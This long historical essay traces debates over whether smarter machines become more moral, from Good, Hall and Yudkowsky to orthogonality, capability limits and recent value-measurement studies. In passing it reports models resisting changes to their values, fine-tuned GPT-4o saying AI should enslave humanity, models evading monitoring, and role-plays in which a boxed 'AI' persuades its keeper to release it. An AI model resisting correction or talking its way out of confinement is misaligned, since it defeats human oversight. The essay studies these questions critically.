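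Altman and Brockman also disagree with Good about how much motivation can achieve. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". A machine that wanted people to remain in charge might be harmless even if nobody understood it, but people couldn't check that it wanted this, or correct the mistake if they were wrong. A limit therefore makes sense as long as they can't verify a machine's motives.

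OpenAI proposes to measure progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8, and a better model that always gives it 1 in 4 has a perplexity of 4. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which in this example falls from 3 bits to 2. They measure it after pretraining, when a model has learned from a large amount of text but has not yet practised tasks through reinforcement learning.

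Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's proposal for a limit but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for one. He also published Anthropic's own loss figures. A Chinese news report from 凤凰网, *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), gives the details.

Loss does not reflect what a model learns through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a combined measure of ability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

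A company could also change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. And a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to give models unintended goals. Anthropic has thousands of environments in which models practise tasks for rewards, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. These environments serve much the same purpose as Moravec's conditioning modules, and tuning them has proved difficult even while people can still understand most of what the models do.

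Kaplan suggested also tracking a model's abilities after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Tracking the speedup would give some warning of the acceleration that Solomonoff described. That warning may be needed soon, since Pachocki thinks AI could contribute to breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

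Better measurements would not settle how to enforce a limit. Constantin noted that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that did not. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on their post, Downes (2026) called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh, because a rule against building models that people can't monitor would constrain companies if someone enforced it. For now, each company would decide whether it had reached the limit.

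## Would a more intelligent machine be a more moral one?

Some writers in the 1980s and 1990s expected machines to become less dangerous as they became more capable. They thought a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out how to behave well, perhaps better than its makers could, so holding it back would only delay the benefits. OpenAI's proposed limit on capability makes sense if more capable machines are instead more dangerous.

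Researchers who expected more intelligent machines to be more moral had several reasons, which are easy to confuse. Moral truths might exist, and a better mind might find more of them. Cooperation might benefit agents so much that any capable one would learn it. Cruelty might come from drives that evolved in animals and that machines would lack. Moral concern might widen as knowledge grows. Any of these claims could be true without the others, so cooperation could be beneficial, for example, even if there were no moral truths.

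### Build the machine first, then ask it

I. J. Good suggested in "Ethical Machines" (1982) that a machine might learn ethics from examples, but he also considered relying on a machine more intelligent than people. *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes his complaint that philosophers were nowhere near solving their problems after 2,500 years. Good asked whether people had to solve those problems before they could design an ethical machine. One alternative that "cannot be ruled out", he wrote, was to build an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it for the solutions.

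It is hard to know whether to accept the machine's answer. Suppose the machine replies that people should stop having children. If they reject this because it conflicts with their moral beliefs, they are testing the machine against the beliefs it was supposed to improve. If they accept it because the machine is so intelligent, they must already trust it to tell them the truth and to care about getting the answer right. Good's shortcut to building an ethical machine therefore requires a machine that is already partly ethical.

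In 1970, Good concluded that a world in which unconscious machines had replaced humanity would have a value of zero. He considered this preferable to many human societies, whose value he judged negative because most of their members lived in misery. If a machine had said this, some people would have called it a deep insight and others a sign that the machine had missed something important, and they could not have settled the disagreement by pointing to the machine's intelligence.

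People can sometimes check an answer they could not have found, such as a mathematical proof. A machine might show them that two of their moral beliefs conflict, and they might then confirm it for themselves. An honest machine could do this even if it were not fully ethical. But there is no agreed way to check a moral argument, and a machine clever enough to discover a new moral truth could probably also make a false moral claim sound convincing.

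A machine that found the correct answer to a moral question would not necessarily act on it. In *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, Bostrom (2006) accepted that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans at ethics, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking, but added that its designers would still have to choose its original motivations.

### Learning to cooperate

The argument from cooperation avoids this problem by giving the machine a selfish reason to behave well. Danielson's tournaments had shown that conditional cooperators can do better than players who always defect. J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who worked on nanotechnology, applied similar reasoning to whole societies. In *Ethics for Machines*, Hall (2000) argued that people inherit an instinct for learning moral codes, much as they inherit one for learning language. In his account, the codes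 vary at random, and those that help a society prosper tend to spread.

Hall expected machines to develop consciences in the same way if people left them alone, but only after many societies of machines had destroyed themselves by fighting. He thought people should build consciences into machines instead of waiting, and that any machine at least as intelligent as a human would see why a conscience was useful and keep it.

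In a later lecture, also called *Ethics for Machines*, Hall connected good behaviour with planning ahead. Early chess programs would take a pawn with the queen because they did not look far enough ahead to see that they would then lose the queen. Cheating can be a similar mistake. Under the payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma table, cheating a cooperative player earns 5 points in one round, and cooperating earns 3. If a player who cheats once faces defection in every later round, the totals are equal after two rounds, at 6 points each. After three, the cheat has 7 points and the cooperator has 9, so a machine that looked three rounds ahead would cooperate.

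But a machine that planned far enough ahead might cooperate only until it no longer needed anyone. Hall's theory gives another reason to doubt that intelligence would make a machine more moral. He thought that old moral codes often contain more wisdom than the people who follow them, because the codes have adapted to long-term effects that nobody understands. When people revise a code by reasoning about it, he wrote, they usually begin by making it suit themselves. A more intelligent machine might be better at justifying such changes.

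One rule that would protect the weak is the "Meta-Golden Rule", under which people treat their inferiors as they would like their superiors to treat them. Vinge attributed it to Good in *Technological Singularity* (1993), a slightly revised version of his NASA talk, but Hall reported that nobody had been able to find it in Good's writings. Vinge liked the rule but admitted that the benefit of following it was hard to state.

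In *Singularity Analysis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (1998) listed ways that people and superintelligences might share a world. One was a pact under which superintelligences everywhere leave a quintillionth of their capacity to the species that created them, because one species in a quintillion may be able to check how earlier superintelligences behaved before building its own. If a superintelligence caught breaking the pact would lose everything, the share it gave up would equal its expected loss from breaking the pact. Yudkowsky gave this scenario a low probability, and nothing guarantees that anyone could punish a machine that cheats.

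### Machines without an animal past

Competition for food, mates and status explains much of human cruelty, but a machine need not have gone through that competition. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard pointed out that people have to accept the competitive motives they evolved with but can design the motives of machines. Hall argued in a chapter of his book *Beyond AI* that machines would lack our animal heritage, and quoted an Asimov character who calls robots "a cleaner, better breed than we are".

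In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky wrote that complicated human traits will no more appear in a program by themselves than pizzas will grow on palm trees. He was answering people who expected AI to be selfish or resentful. But compassion is also a complicated trait that evolved, so a machine with no evolved drives would start out neither cruel nor kind.

Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues argued in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that a machine could be dangerous because it was indifferent to people, even if it bore them no malice. Similarly, people who drain a marsh to build houses harm the frogs without meaning them any ill. Hibbard's point that people can design a machine's motives also implies that the machine might not be safe, since they could design those motives badly. He called for a political movement to regulate them.

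### Does concern widen with knowledge?

Hall thought that nearly all the moral progress of his lifetime had come from extending consideration to more people. He had seen some of that progress as a schoolchild in 1960s Mississippi. He expected the trend to extend to animals, ecosystems and machines, and concluded that people had a duty to build machines morally better than themselves.

History is less encouraging than this suggests. Hall himself called the twentieth century the "Genocide Century", though it was also a time of enormous scientific progress. People now know far more about what animals can feel than they did in 1900, yet they slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year. Where concern has widened, knowledge may not have been the main cause. Excluded groups often won their rights by organising, and Hall thought groups merged their moral codes largely for the advantages in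 trade and security. He added that this works when competition for resources is not too great, a condition that would not hold if a machine wanted the Earth's resources for something else.

### Progress and competition among the Extropians

The Extropians' best-known document, Max More's "Extropian Principles", called for unlimited growth in intelligence and wisdom, and for continual moral self-improvement through reason and personal responsibility. More, who revised it several times in the 1990s, treated moral improvement as something people would have to work at, alongside becoming more intelligent, although the Extropians are often remembered for assuming that progress would take care of morality. The document was mainly about how people should improve themselves, and More said little in it about machines with different values.

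The economist Robin Hanson explained how values might change without anyone becoming wiser. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994), published in the magazine *Extropy*, supposes that engineers learn to copy human brains into computers before they learn to build AI from scratch. The copies, or uploads, start with ordinary human values. But an upload can duplicate itself quickly and cheaply, so Darwinian selection could again become a powerful influence on human values.

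Suppose that 1,000 people upload themselves. Of these, 990 refuse to make copies, while the other 10 copy themselves once a month, as do their copies, because they think even a hard life is worth living. After a year the 10 have become 40,960, about 98% of the population. Most of the population now holds their view, although nobody has changed their mind or discovered a moral truth. In Hanson's scenario, wages fall as the copies multiply, and most uploads value life even when it is hard or short. He was fairly cheerful about this because he expected total wealth to rise.

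Selection of this kind need not favour cruelty, since Hanson's uploads might be pleasant to deal with. In *Re: Moravec article available*, a post to the Extropians list, Hanson (2000) picked out a passage in which Moravec made a similar argument about immortals. Moravec wrote that they would have to change "in directions not of your own choosing" to survive in the long run.

Nick Bostrom, then a doctoral student in London, argued that a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. He was writing in an exchange about Vinge's singularity that *Extropy* published online in 1998. He thought people were wrong to expect any sufficiently intelligent being to rebel and adopt some worthier goal. Such rebellion might be a law of human psychology, though he doubted even this, and a machine need not have a human psychology. His 1997 paper "Predictions from Philosophy?"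 urged philosophers to work on questions such as the consequences of superintelligence, and "How Long Before Superintelligence?" (1998) estimated when it might arrive.

This is nearly the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named fourteen years later. He expressed much less worry here than in his later work, because he seemed to regard giving a machine the wrong values as an avoidable accident. In the same exchange, More gave a reason for calm that did not depend on the machine's values. He thought even a superintelligence would have to deal with people and work within the existing economy for some time.

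### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky's change of view is the best documented. *AI Risk & Opportunity* notes that the Extropians list's early posts are private, but its archive from 1996 on is public, so readers can follow his views almost year by year.

In November 1996, when he was 17, Yudkowsky announced his essay "Staring into the Singularity" to the list. His post, *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (1996), summarised the essay's practical advice as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He believed that the superintelligences, which he called Powers after the beings in one of Vinge's novels, would be ethical. Two weeks later, after another member compared this belief to religious faith, he set out his argument for it in *Re: Singularity-worship* (1996).

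Yudkowsky began with everyday goals. Someone may cross a room to get a tissue, but has no reason to if one is already within reach. An intelligent mind therefore benefits from asking what justifies each of its goals. If it keeps asking, it eventually reaches goals that evolution or upbringing supplied without any justification. A mind that questions everything will then look for a goal that justifies itself, which he called the Meaning of Life. He expected this goal to be the same for every mind, and he expected the Powers to find and follow it. He warned that imposing laws of robotics on them could backfire badly by getting in the way of this.

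The argument fails when the questions reach the final goal. The person who stays seated still wants a tissue, and uses that goal to judge whether crossing the room is worthwhile. Without some goal, a mind would have no standard for judging another goal unjustified. A machine could notice that nothing further justifies its final goal and still pursue it. Even if every existing goal lacks a justification, this doesn't show that a self-justifying one exists.

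Yudkowsky also had an answer for anyone who doubted that life had an objective meaning. Let *p* be the probability that it does, and V(*a*) the value that an action *a* would then have. If life has no meaning, he thought, every action is worth nothing. The expected value of *a* is therefore:

*p* × V(*a*) + (1 − *p*) × 0

The second term is always zero, so it cannot affect which action is best. As long as *p* is greater than zero, people should act as if life has a meaning and hurry to build the machine that will find it. In *Singularity Analysis* he accepted that superintelligences might conclude that all goals were worthless and stop acting, but he gave this possibility no weight in deciding what to do.

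Setting the second term to zero is a mistake, because people will still care whether they and their children live even if the universe contains no objective purpose. The term should include what happens to them, and building a machine that might kill everyone then no longer looks like a bet with nothing to lose.

By 1998 Yudkowsky had given up part of his original view. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), he told the list that "Staring into the Singularity" had got a lot wrong. He was still sure that the Powers would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them from taking people apart for their atoms, because the right goal might require it. He suggested that this might not be so terrible if humanity died giving birth to something greater, and his commitment to reaching the singularity hardly changed.

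*Singularity Analysis* explains why Yudkowsky was still confident about the Powers' goals. He wrote that "questions of morality are questions of truth", and argued that a mind that keeps redesigning itself will tend to keep truths and lose arbitrary goals. Once an arbitrary goal is lost, nothing will bring it back. If each redesign has a 1% chance of losing such a goal, the goal has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 redesigns. Yudkowsky gave an 85% probability that rational goals would be certain to win at some level of intelligence. The last item on his list of ways to share the world was a superintelligence with arbitrary goals, perhaps programmed by people. He called this wildly improbable and "incredibly dangerous", and warned people not to try it.

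He helped found the Singularity Institute in July 2000 to build such a mind. A note added to *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) says this made much of the document obsolete, but the first changes it mentions are practical, such as no longer planning to develop the AI as open source.

*Creating Friendly AI*, which the institute published in June 2001, takes a very different view of where goals come from. Yudkowsky answered the worry that an AI would serve its own goals instead of humanity's by asking, "Where would these goals come from?" He argued that programmers would have to design a mind that wanted to be benevolent, although he had told them in 1998 not to attempt this. He also advised them to plan for a machine so powerful that it did not need to cooperate with anyone, which meant they could not rely on More's economy to restrain it.

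He now had an answer to his argument about fading goals. Gandhi was free to become evil, but he cared about people, and he could see that they would suffer if he did. Like a robot company that judges every plan by its present law, an AI that cared about people would reject any change that made it stop caring. The 1% risk would apply only to changes whose effects it failed to foresee. But an AI with a bad goal would protect that goal just as carefully, so the programmers had to get the design right before the AI became powerful.

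Yudkowsky had not entirely given up on convergence. He wrote that an ideal Friendly AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was, and that people might come to trust its philosophy more than theirs. But he now based this on the mental processes humans share for forming moral views. He no longer expected every possible mind to reach the same conclusions, but hoped that people's conclusions would be similar enough for a machine to learn from.

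In blog posts in 2008, Yudkowsky criticised his earlier belief that any superintelligence would automatically do what was right. He said he began to think seriously about designing an AI's morality only around 2000, at first as a precaution in case there was no objective morality. He recalled that in 2001 he was changing his position gradually without admitting he had been wrong, and said he recognised the full mistake only later. The early texts support this account, including the part about 2001. They also show that he had accepted the possibility of human extinction by 1998, two years before he began to design goals. The danger alone did not change his mind, because he thought at the time that extinction might be the right outcome.

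Three years later, Yudkowsky (2004) returned to something like Good's proposal. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* suggested giving an AI the aim of working out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. The machine would still do the philosophical work, but the question would be about human beings, so there would at least be facts about them to check its answer against. The designers would still have to give it the goal of carrying out the answer, and decide what it should do if people's improved wishes conflicted.

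### The orthogonality thesis and its critics

Bostrom argued in his orthogonality thesis that even a superintelligence might care only about making paperclips. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. He allowed exceptions. For instance, a very simple mind could not hold a complicated goal, and a mind that wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

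Many philosophers, following David Hume, think that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. If they are right, no amount of knowledge will give a machine a new final goal. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis does not depend on this view. He argued that even if a fully rational being had to be moral, a machine could be superb at planning without being fully rational in that sense.

Moral realists, who hold that there are moral truths independent of what anyone wants, need not accept Hume's view. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain normally, except that he doesn't care about any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. He makes no mistake about the facts or about how to get what he wants, yet his preference seems irrational. If a final goal can be irrational in itself, a perfectly rational mind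 would not have it, and might reject the goal of making paperclips for the same reason.

Parfit's example persuasively shows that the man is irrational, but he could still be very good at scheduling his pain for Tuesdays. Similarly, even if a paperclip machine's goal were irrational, the machine would still pursue it, including by turning people into paperclips.

The transhumanist philosopher David Pearce tied morality more closely to knowledge. He argued that a mind that fully understood someone else's agony would know what it was like from the inside, and would have the same reason to stop it as the person suffering. A machine that did not care would therefore be ignorant of something important. This may be true, but the ignorance would not necessarily make the machine worse at engineering or strategy. Pearce's argument gives people a reason to deny that such a machine is truly superintelligent,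 but the machine could still harm them.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raised a sharper objection in 2021. They argued that warnings about superintelligence use "intelligence" in two senses. The machine is supposed to outdo people in everything, which would include reflecting on what is worth doing. But in the orthogonality thesis, intelligence is only skill at reaching a given goal. If the machine can reflect on its goals, it might change them, and if it can't, it may not be able to outwit humanity. This shows that moving from one sense to the other requires an argument. But a machine could examine its goals and, like Gandhi, see no reason to change them.

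The thesis is also only about which minds are possible. Goertzel (2015), an AI researcher who reviewed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* at length, thought that the minds people build may be much less varied. This is a fair point, since people don't pick machines at random from all possible minds, but how reassuring it is depends on how they build them.

### Measuring the values of language models

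Since 2025 researchers have been able to examine how values vary with ability in real systems. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and several universities did so in "Utility Engineering" (2025). They gave language models many pairs of outcomes, such as receiving some money or saving a number of lives, and asked which the model preferred. They then assigned each outcome *x* an average value μ and a spread σ that would best explain the choices, using the following formula:

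P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ turns the result into a probability. If *x* is worth 1 point more than *y* and each σ² is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. If its choices are inconsistent, no set of values will fit them well.

The formula fitted more capable models better, and they were less likely to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Their values were also more alike, as convergence would predict, but the values they shared were not obviously moral. GPT-4o's choices implied that a life in Pakistan was worth more than one in China, and a life in China more than one in the United States. More capable models were also more opposed to having their values changed in future, as Yudkowsky's Gandhi argument predicts whether the values are good or bad.

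The measurements are somewhat fragile. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed later in 2025 that the measured preferences can shift with small changes in how researchers put the question, including whether a model may decline to choose. The similarity between models also has a more ordinary explanation than moral truth. Companies train them on much the same human text and correct them in similar ways, and a more capable model learns more thoroughly from both. More capable models could therefore agree more closely even where the text or corrections are wrong, just as students who learn from the same textbook come to share its errors.

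Another experiment is more directly relevant to orthogonality because it changed a model's apparent values while leaving most of its ability intact. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. The model then gave malicious answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humanity. The same training did not have this effect when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code for a class. The results, which *Nature* published in January 2026, show that a 2024 model's ability did not prevent its values from changing.

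That is evidence against the simplest version of moral convergence, in which ability by itself brings good values. It can't rule out convergence at a much higher level of ability, where Yudkowsky had expected it in 1998. A better test would be to train a series of increasingly capable models towards very different goals from the start, and see whether those goals converged. At the highest levels of ability, this would mean building powerful machines with bad goals in the hope that their goals would improve.

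## Did these debates shape the field of AI alignment?

Judging by who read, taught, employed or wrote to whom, the transhumanists had a large influence on AI alignment, and research on reinforcement learning supplied many of the field's methods. The people who first called for machine ethics had surprisingly little effect, even on the later field of that name.

### From the Extropians to the Singularity Institute

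The transhumanists' influence is the easiest to follow because many of the people involved knew one another.

| People | Evidence of a connection |
|---|---|
| Minsky and Drexler | Minsky chaired Drexler's doctoral committee and wrote the foreword to *Engines of Creation* |
| Minsky and Vinge | Minsky wrote the afterword to *True Names* |
| Drexler and Vinge | Vinge answered Drexler by name in his 1993 talk |
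| Vinge and Yudkowsky | Yudkowsky called superintelligences "Powers", after the beings in one of Vinge's novels |
| The Extropians and Yudkowsky | He posted to their list from 1996 and sent them a draft of *Creating Friendly AI* |
| The Extropians and Bostrom | Bostrom took part in *Extropy*'s 1998 exchange about the singularity |
| Yudkowsky and Bostrom | Yudkowsky wrote a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom co-edited |
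| Bostrom and Drexler | Drexler worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005 |

Minsky knew Drexler and Vinge, but it is harder to show that they passed his arguments on to anyone. In his 1993 talk, Vinge argued from the speed of a superhuman mind and the fierce competition among its makers, whereas Minsky's afterword was about muddled wishes and careless design. Drexler did not publish Minsky's remark about chess until 2015. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, which Vinge quoted, clearly did spread, as did Vinge's own claim that nobody could keep a superhuman mind confined.

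According to *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel on 27 July 2000. Until 2006 its stated purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The best-known source of warnings about superintelligence therefore began as a plan to build one, while Yudkowsky was still changing his mind about whether such a machine would be good by nature. The institute turned only later to reducing the risk from machines that others might build.

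In 2002 Yudkowsky began an informal test of Vinge's claim about confinement. He played an AI trying to talk its way out of a box, and a volunteer played its keeper. The chronology lists two sessions that year and one in 2005, and the keeper let the AI out each time. Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret and later said he had lost two more sessions. A volunteer in a role-play is a poor substitute for a real guard, so the sessions are better evidence of Vinge's influence on Yudkowsky than of whether confinement would work.

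Yudkowsky began writing for Robin Hanson's blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2006, and his posts there became the basis of the online forum LessWrong, where many later safety researchers first learned about the subject. The same circle also had ties to AI companies. According to the journalist Cade Metz's *Genius Makers* (2021), Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg approached the investor Peter Thiel through the institute's 2010 Singularity Summit, and he invested in the company they were starting, DeepMind. Thiel was also one of the main early donors to AI safety.

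### The machine ethics of 2005

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson co-chaired an AAAI symposium on machine ethics in autumn 2005. Two years later, they set out the new field's aims in *AI Magazine*, which had published Waldrop's call for machine ethics in 1987.

The Andersons' bibliography does not include Waldrop, Gips or Danielson, so it gives no evidence that the earlier debates led to their work. As examples of fears about intelligent machines, they cited Karel Čapek's 1920 robot play, Arthur C. Clarke's *2001*, and the computer scientist Bill Joy, who had urged people in a 2000 *Wired* article to give up dangerous technologies.

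The Andersons' approach nevertheless closely resembles Gips's. Both scored an action with a sum over everyone affected, and the Andersons calculated each person's share by multiplying the intensity of their pleasure by its duration and probability. Both then turned to W. D. Ross's account of conflicting duties. Anyone who studied moral philosophy could have taken the sum from Jeremy Bentham and the duties from Ross, so the two schemes could easily match without any contact between Gips and the Andersons.

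The Andersons went further than Gips by having a program learn how to settle conflicts between duties. In their dilemma, a patient refuses treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. They scored each option from −2 to +2 on avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy, which produced 18 possible cases. They gave the program ethicists' answers to four, and it found a rule that gave the right answers to the other 14. The rule was to try again if the patient's decision was not fully autonomous and accepting it would cause any harm or lose a great deal of benefit. The health worker would therefore try again with a patient who refused a life-saving antibiotic out of an irrational fear, but not with one who refused it after calm and informed thought. This is progress on Gips's problem of conflicting rules, though only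 for one narrow dilemma, and somebody still has to supply the scores.

Machine ethics already existed as a field when researchers took up the older writers' work. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen discussed Danielson's and Gips's work in *Moral Machines* (2008). The Andersons' anthology, *Machine Ethics* (2011), reprinted Gips's paper and Clarke's study of Asimov. Waldrop used the name "machine ethics" first, but it is so obvious that later researchers could have thought of it independently.

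### Learning what people want

In reinforcement learning, the connections run mostly from teachers to students. After Ng and Russell published their methods for inferring rewards from behaviour, Ng moved to Stanford, where Pieter Abbeel was one of his first doctoral students. In 2004 Abbeel and Ng used the idea to train programs from demonstrations. Abbeel later became a professor at Berkeley. In 2016 he, Russell, Anca Dragan and their student Dylan Hadfield-Menell described a game in which a robot tries to maximise a person's reward but only the person knows what it is. Russell founded a centre at Berkeley that year to work on such problems.

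In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, among them Legg, replaced demonstrations with comparisons. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a program's behaviour and asked which was better. They assumed that people would choose clip A over clip B with the following probability, where *r* is the total reward in a clip:

P(A over B) = exp(*r*(A)) / (exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B)))

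"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) described a way to learn a reward function from people's choices between pairs of short video clips of an AI system's behavior. If the function scores one clip 1 point higher than the other, people should choose that clip about 73% of the time. The researchers adjusted the function to fit people's actual choices, so nobody had to write it by hand. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Developers later used the same approach to train language models.

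"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) cited Ng and Russell on inferring rewards, and Bostrom and Russell on the danger of machines whose objectives differ from ours. It therefore drew on both a method from reinforcement learning and a worry that the transhumanists had done much to develop. Its formula for learning from human preferences comes from a 1952 method for ranking things by paired comparisons.

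Researchers can also adopt a method without sharing the worry. In 2015 Ng compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell reached the opposite view. By 2010 the textbook he wrote with Norvig cited Yudkowsky on how to design a Friendly AI, which brought the Singularity Institute to the attention of ordinary computer science students.

The transhumanists and the machine ethicists were slower to notice each other. The Andersons' 2007 bibliography has no entry for Good, Vinge, Bostrom or Yudkowsky. Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, has none for Waldrop, Gips or Danielson, although all three published before its 1993 cut-off. These omissions are partly excusable because the timeline was about catastrophic risk. Also in 2012, Muehlhauser and Louie Helm did address machine ethics in "The Singularity and Machine Ethics".

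### Why most AI researchers left the subject alone

AI researchers had discussed the dangers of AI well before the 1980s. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, used archives to reconstruct a 1972 conference on Lake Como. Donald Michie organised it for ten men, most of them AI researchers, and gave them a paper on the ultraintelligent machine by Good, his close friend since their wartime codebreaking. The risks they listed included losing control of systems too complex to understand, automated city networks that disregarded human values, and cut-throat international competition. Michie also asked them on both the first and last days whether the risk of an "ultimate 'take-over'" was significant. They then signed a conclusion that AI needed more time to develop, and promised no further work.

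McCarthy, who attended the conference, said it was too early to speculate. Powell calls this kind of claim disingenuous, since the group had speculated freely, and argues that the researchers were partly protecting their funding. The applied mathematician James Lighthill was then writing a damaging report on AI for the British government. Michie had first planned to discuss only threats, but he widened the programme to include benefits as the report's publication approached. The timing fits Powell's argument, but someone can honestly list dangers and still think it too early to act on them, and McCarthy seems to have believed that AI itself would help people choose better policies. Michie, who had the most to fear from Lighthill's report, still asked for £4,000 for a two-year study and tried in three successive years to hold another conference, but his colleagues showed little interest.

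Waldrop made a similar attempt in August 1984, on a panel at AAAI's conference in Austin. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) reproduces the discussion. The chairman, Drew McDermott of Yale, asked the audience to imagine an "AI Winter" in which the Strategic Computing programme had failed, every start-up had gone bankrupt, and researchers were hurriedly renaming their projects.

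Waldrop had just come from an annual seminar run by Isaac Asimov, where members of the public spent several days drafting a "human impact statement" for AI. Minsky was one of the experts there. The participants were most passionate about computers in schools. They feared surveillance, unemployment and becoming cogs in a vast machine. Even "Frankenstein Anxiety", the phrase that sounds most like a fear of rebellious robots, was Waldrop's name for the fear of unemployment. He urged AI researchers to take a position on such fears as a community, just as people expected physicists to care about arms control.

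Roger Schank of Yale, who spoke next, said that the press was irrelevant and that the general public's beliefs made no difference. He worried instead that disappointed executives at big companies would complain to the government. The other speakers and the audience discussed funding, training and whether any expert systems were succeeding. Nobody took up Waldrop's suggestion, but this does not prove indifference, because McDermott had asked the panel about expectations. McCarthy announced from the floor that anyone who wanted AAAI to sponsor a workshop on a special topic should contact him, but the symposium on machine ethics came 21 years later.

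Some AI researchers studied the social effects of their work, but they mostly focused on issues other than machine values. Rosenberg's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society* (1988), a technical report from the University of British Columbia, mainly covers work, privacy, decision-making and social organisation. Rosenberg feared that companies would treat the rules in an expert system as the whole truth about a subject, with the force of "a state religion". He also asked how people would earn a living if robots did most of the work, and noted that optimists rarely explained how society would move from relying on wages to sharing wealth.

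Rosenberg knew the idea of a machine that follows its purpose too literally from stories such as Jack Williamson's. He called this the science fiction version of a real problem, the gradual loss of human decisions to machines, and moved on to missile defence and the Iranian airliner that an American cruiser had shot down that summer. It was reasonable to put these first, because people had already died. He also recorded that when Weizenbaum looked further ahead in 1976, warning that speech recognition would make it easy for governments to monitor telephone calls, his colleagues derided him and accused him of paranoia.

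Researchers writing in the AIList digests were touchy about their reputation. In the AIList Digest for 2 September 1983, Fernando Pereira of SRI warned that careless methods would help AI's detractors, who already had a long list of "unfulfilled promises". A week later, Richard Treitel wrote that Lighthill's report had made AI "virtually a dirty word in Britain for ten years", and that most people there still thought "AI" stood for artificial insemination.

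Another exchange came close to the subject of machine values. A contributor named Jay defined an intelligence as something that acts, judges the results as better, the same or worse, and changes its behaviour to get more "goodness" and less "badness". A reader at MIT replied that a flatworm would meet this definition because it can learn a simple maze, and suggested distinguishing levels of complexity. Neither asked who would decide what counted as good, the question raised by Wiener's bottle factory.

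Several explanations for the neglect are plausible, but they fit some periods better than others. Fear of losing funding fits Britain in 1972 better than America in 1984, when, according to Schank, a DARPA official complained of having more money than researchers to spend it. American researchers were more afraid of repeating old mistakes. Muehlhauser (2016) studied past forecasts and found only three published predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by David Waltz. He thinks the failed predictions of the 1960s had taught experts caution. Researchers trying not to overstate what machines could do had good reason not to warn that machines might take over.

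The weakness of the machines probably mattered most, because it made them hard to feel threatened by. Schank told the panel that ten years earlier he had expected to reach his goals in ten years, and that he now might not reach them in fifty. According to Rosenberg, most industrial robots still worked "in the dark", repeating fixed movements on parts that someone had to place exactly. But weakness cannot be the whole explanation, since Michie's group had worried about losing control of even weaker machines.

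Later events support this ranking. By 2015 AI companies had far more money at stake than in 1984, yet thousands of people, including many leading AI researchers, signed an open letter calling for research to keep AI beneficial. If fear of losing funding had been the main obstacle, they should have stayed quiet. The difference was that neural networks were improving quickly. The comparison is imperfect because Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and new donors had also made the subject more respectable by then.

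### Histories by insiders and critics

Muehlhauser was running the Singularity Institute when he wrote his timeline, and he chose entries that anticipated the institute's concerns. One reader called the timeline "cherry picked" because it left out the many qualified people who doubted those concerns. When Muehlhauser asked who had criticised them before 1993, the reader replied that nobody bothers to criticise an idea until it becomes popular.

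In fact, Samuel had been one such critic ever since his reply to Wiener. The timeline includes neither of them. Wiener's absence is especially informative because an insider looking for forerunners would have had good reason to include him. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, a writer named Jonah Sinick pointed out in 2013 that Wiener's article resembled Yudkowsky's thinking, and Russell and Allan Dafoe cited the article in 2016. This suggests that the institute's arguments owed little to Wiener directly, and that researchers came to regard him as a forerunner later.

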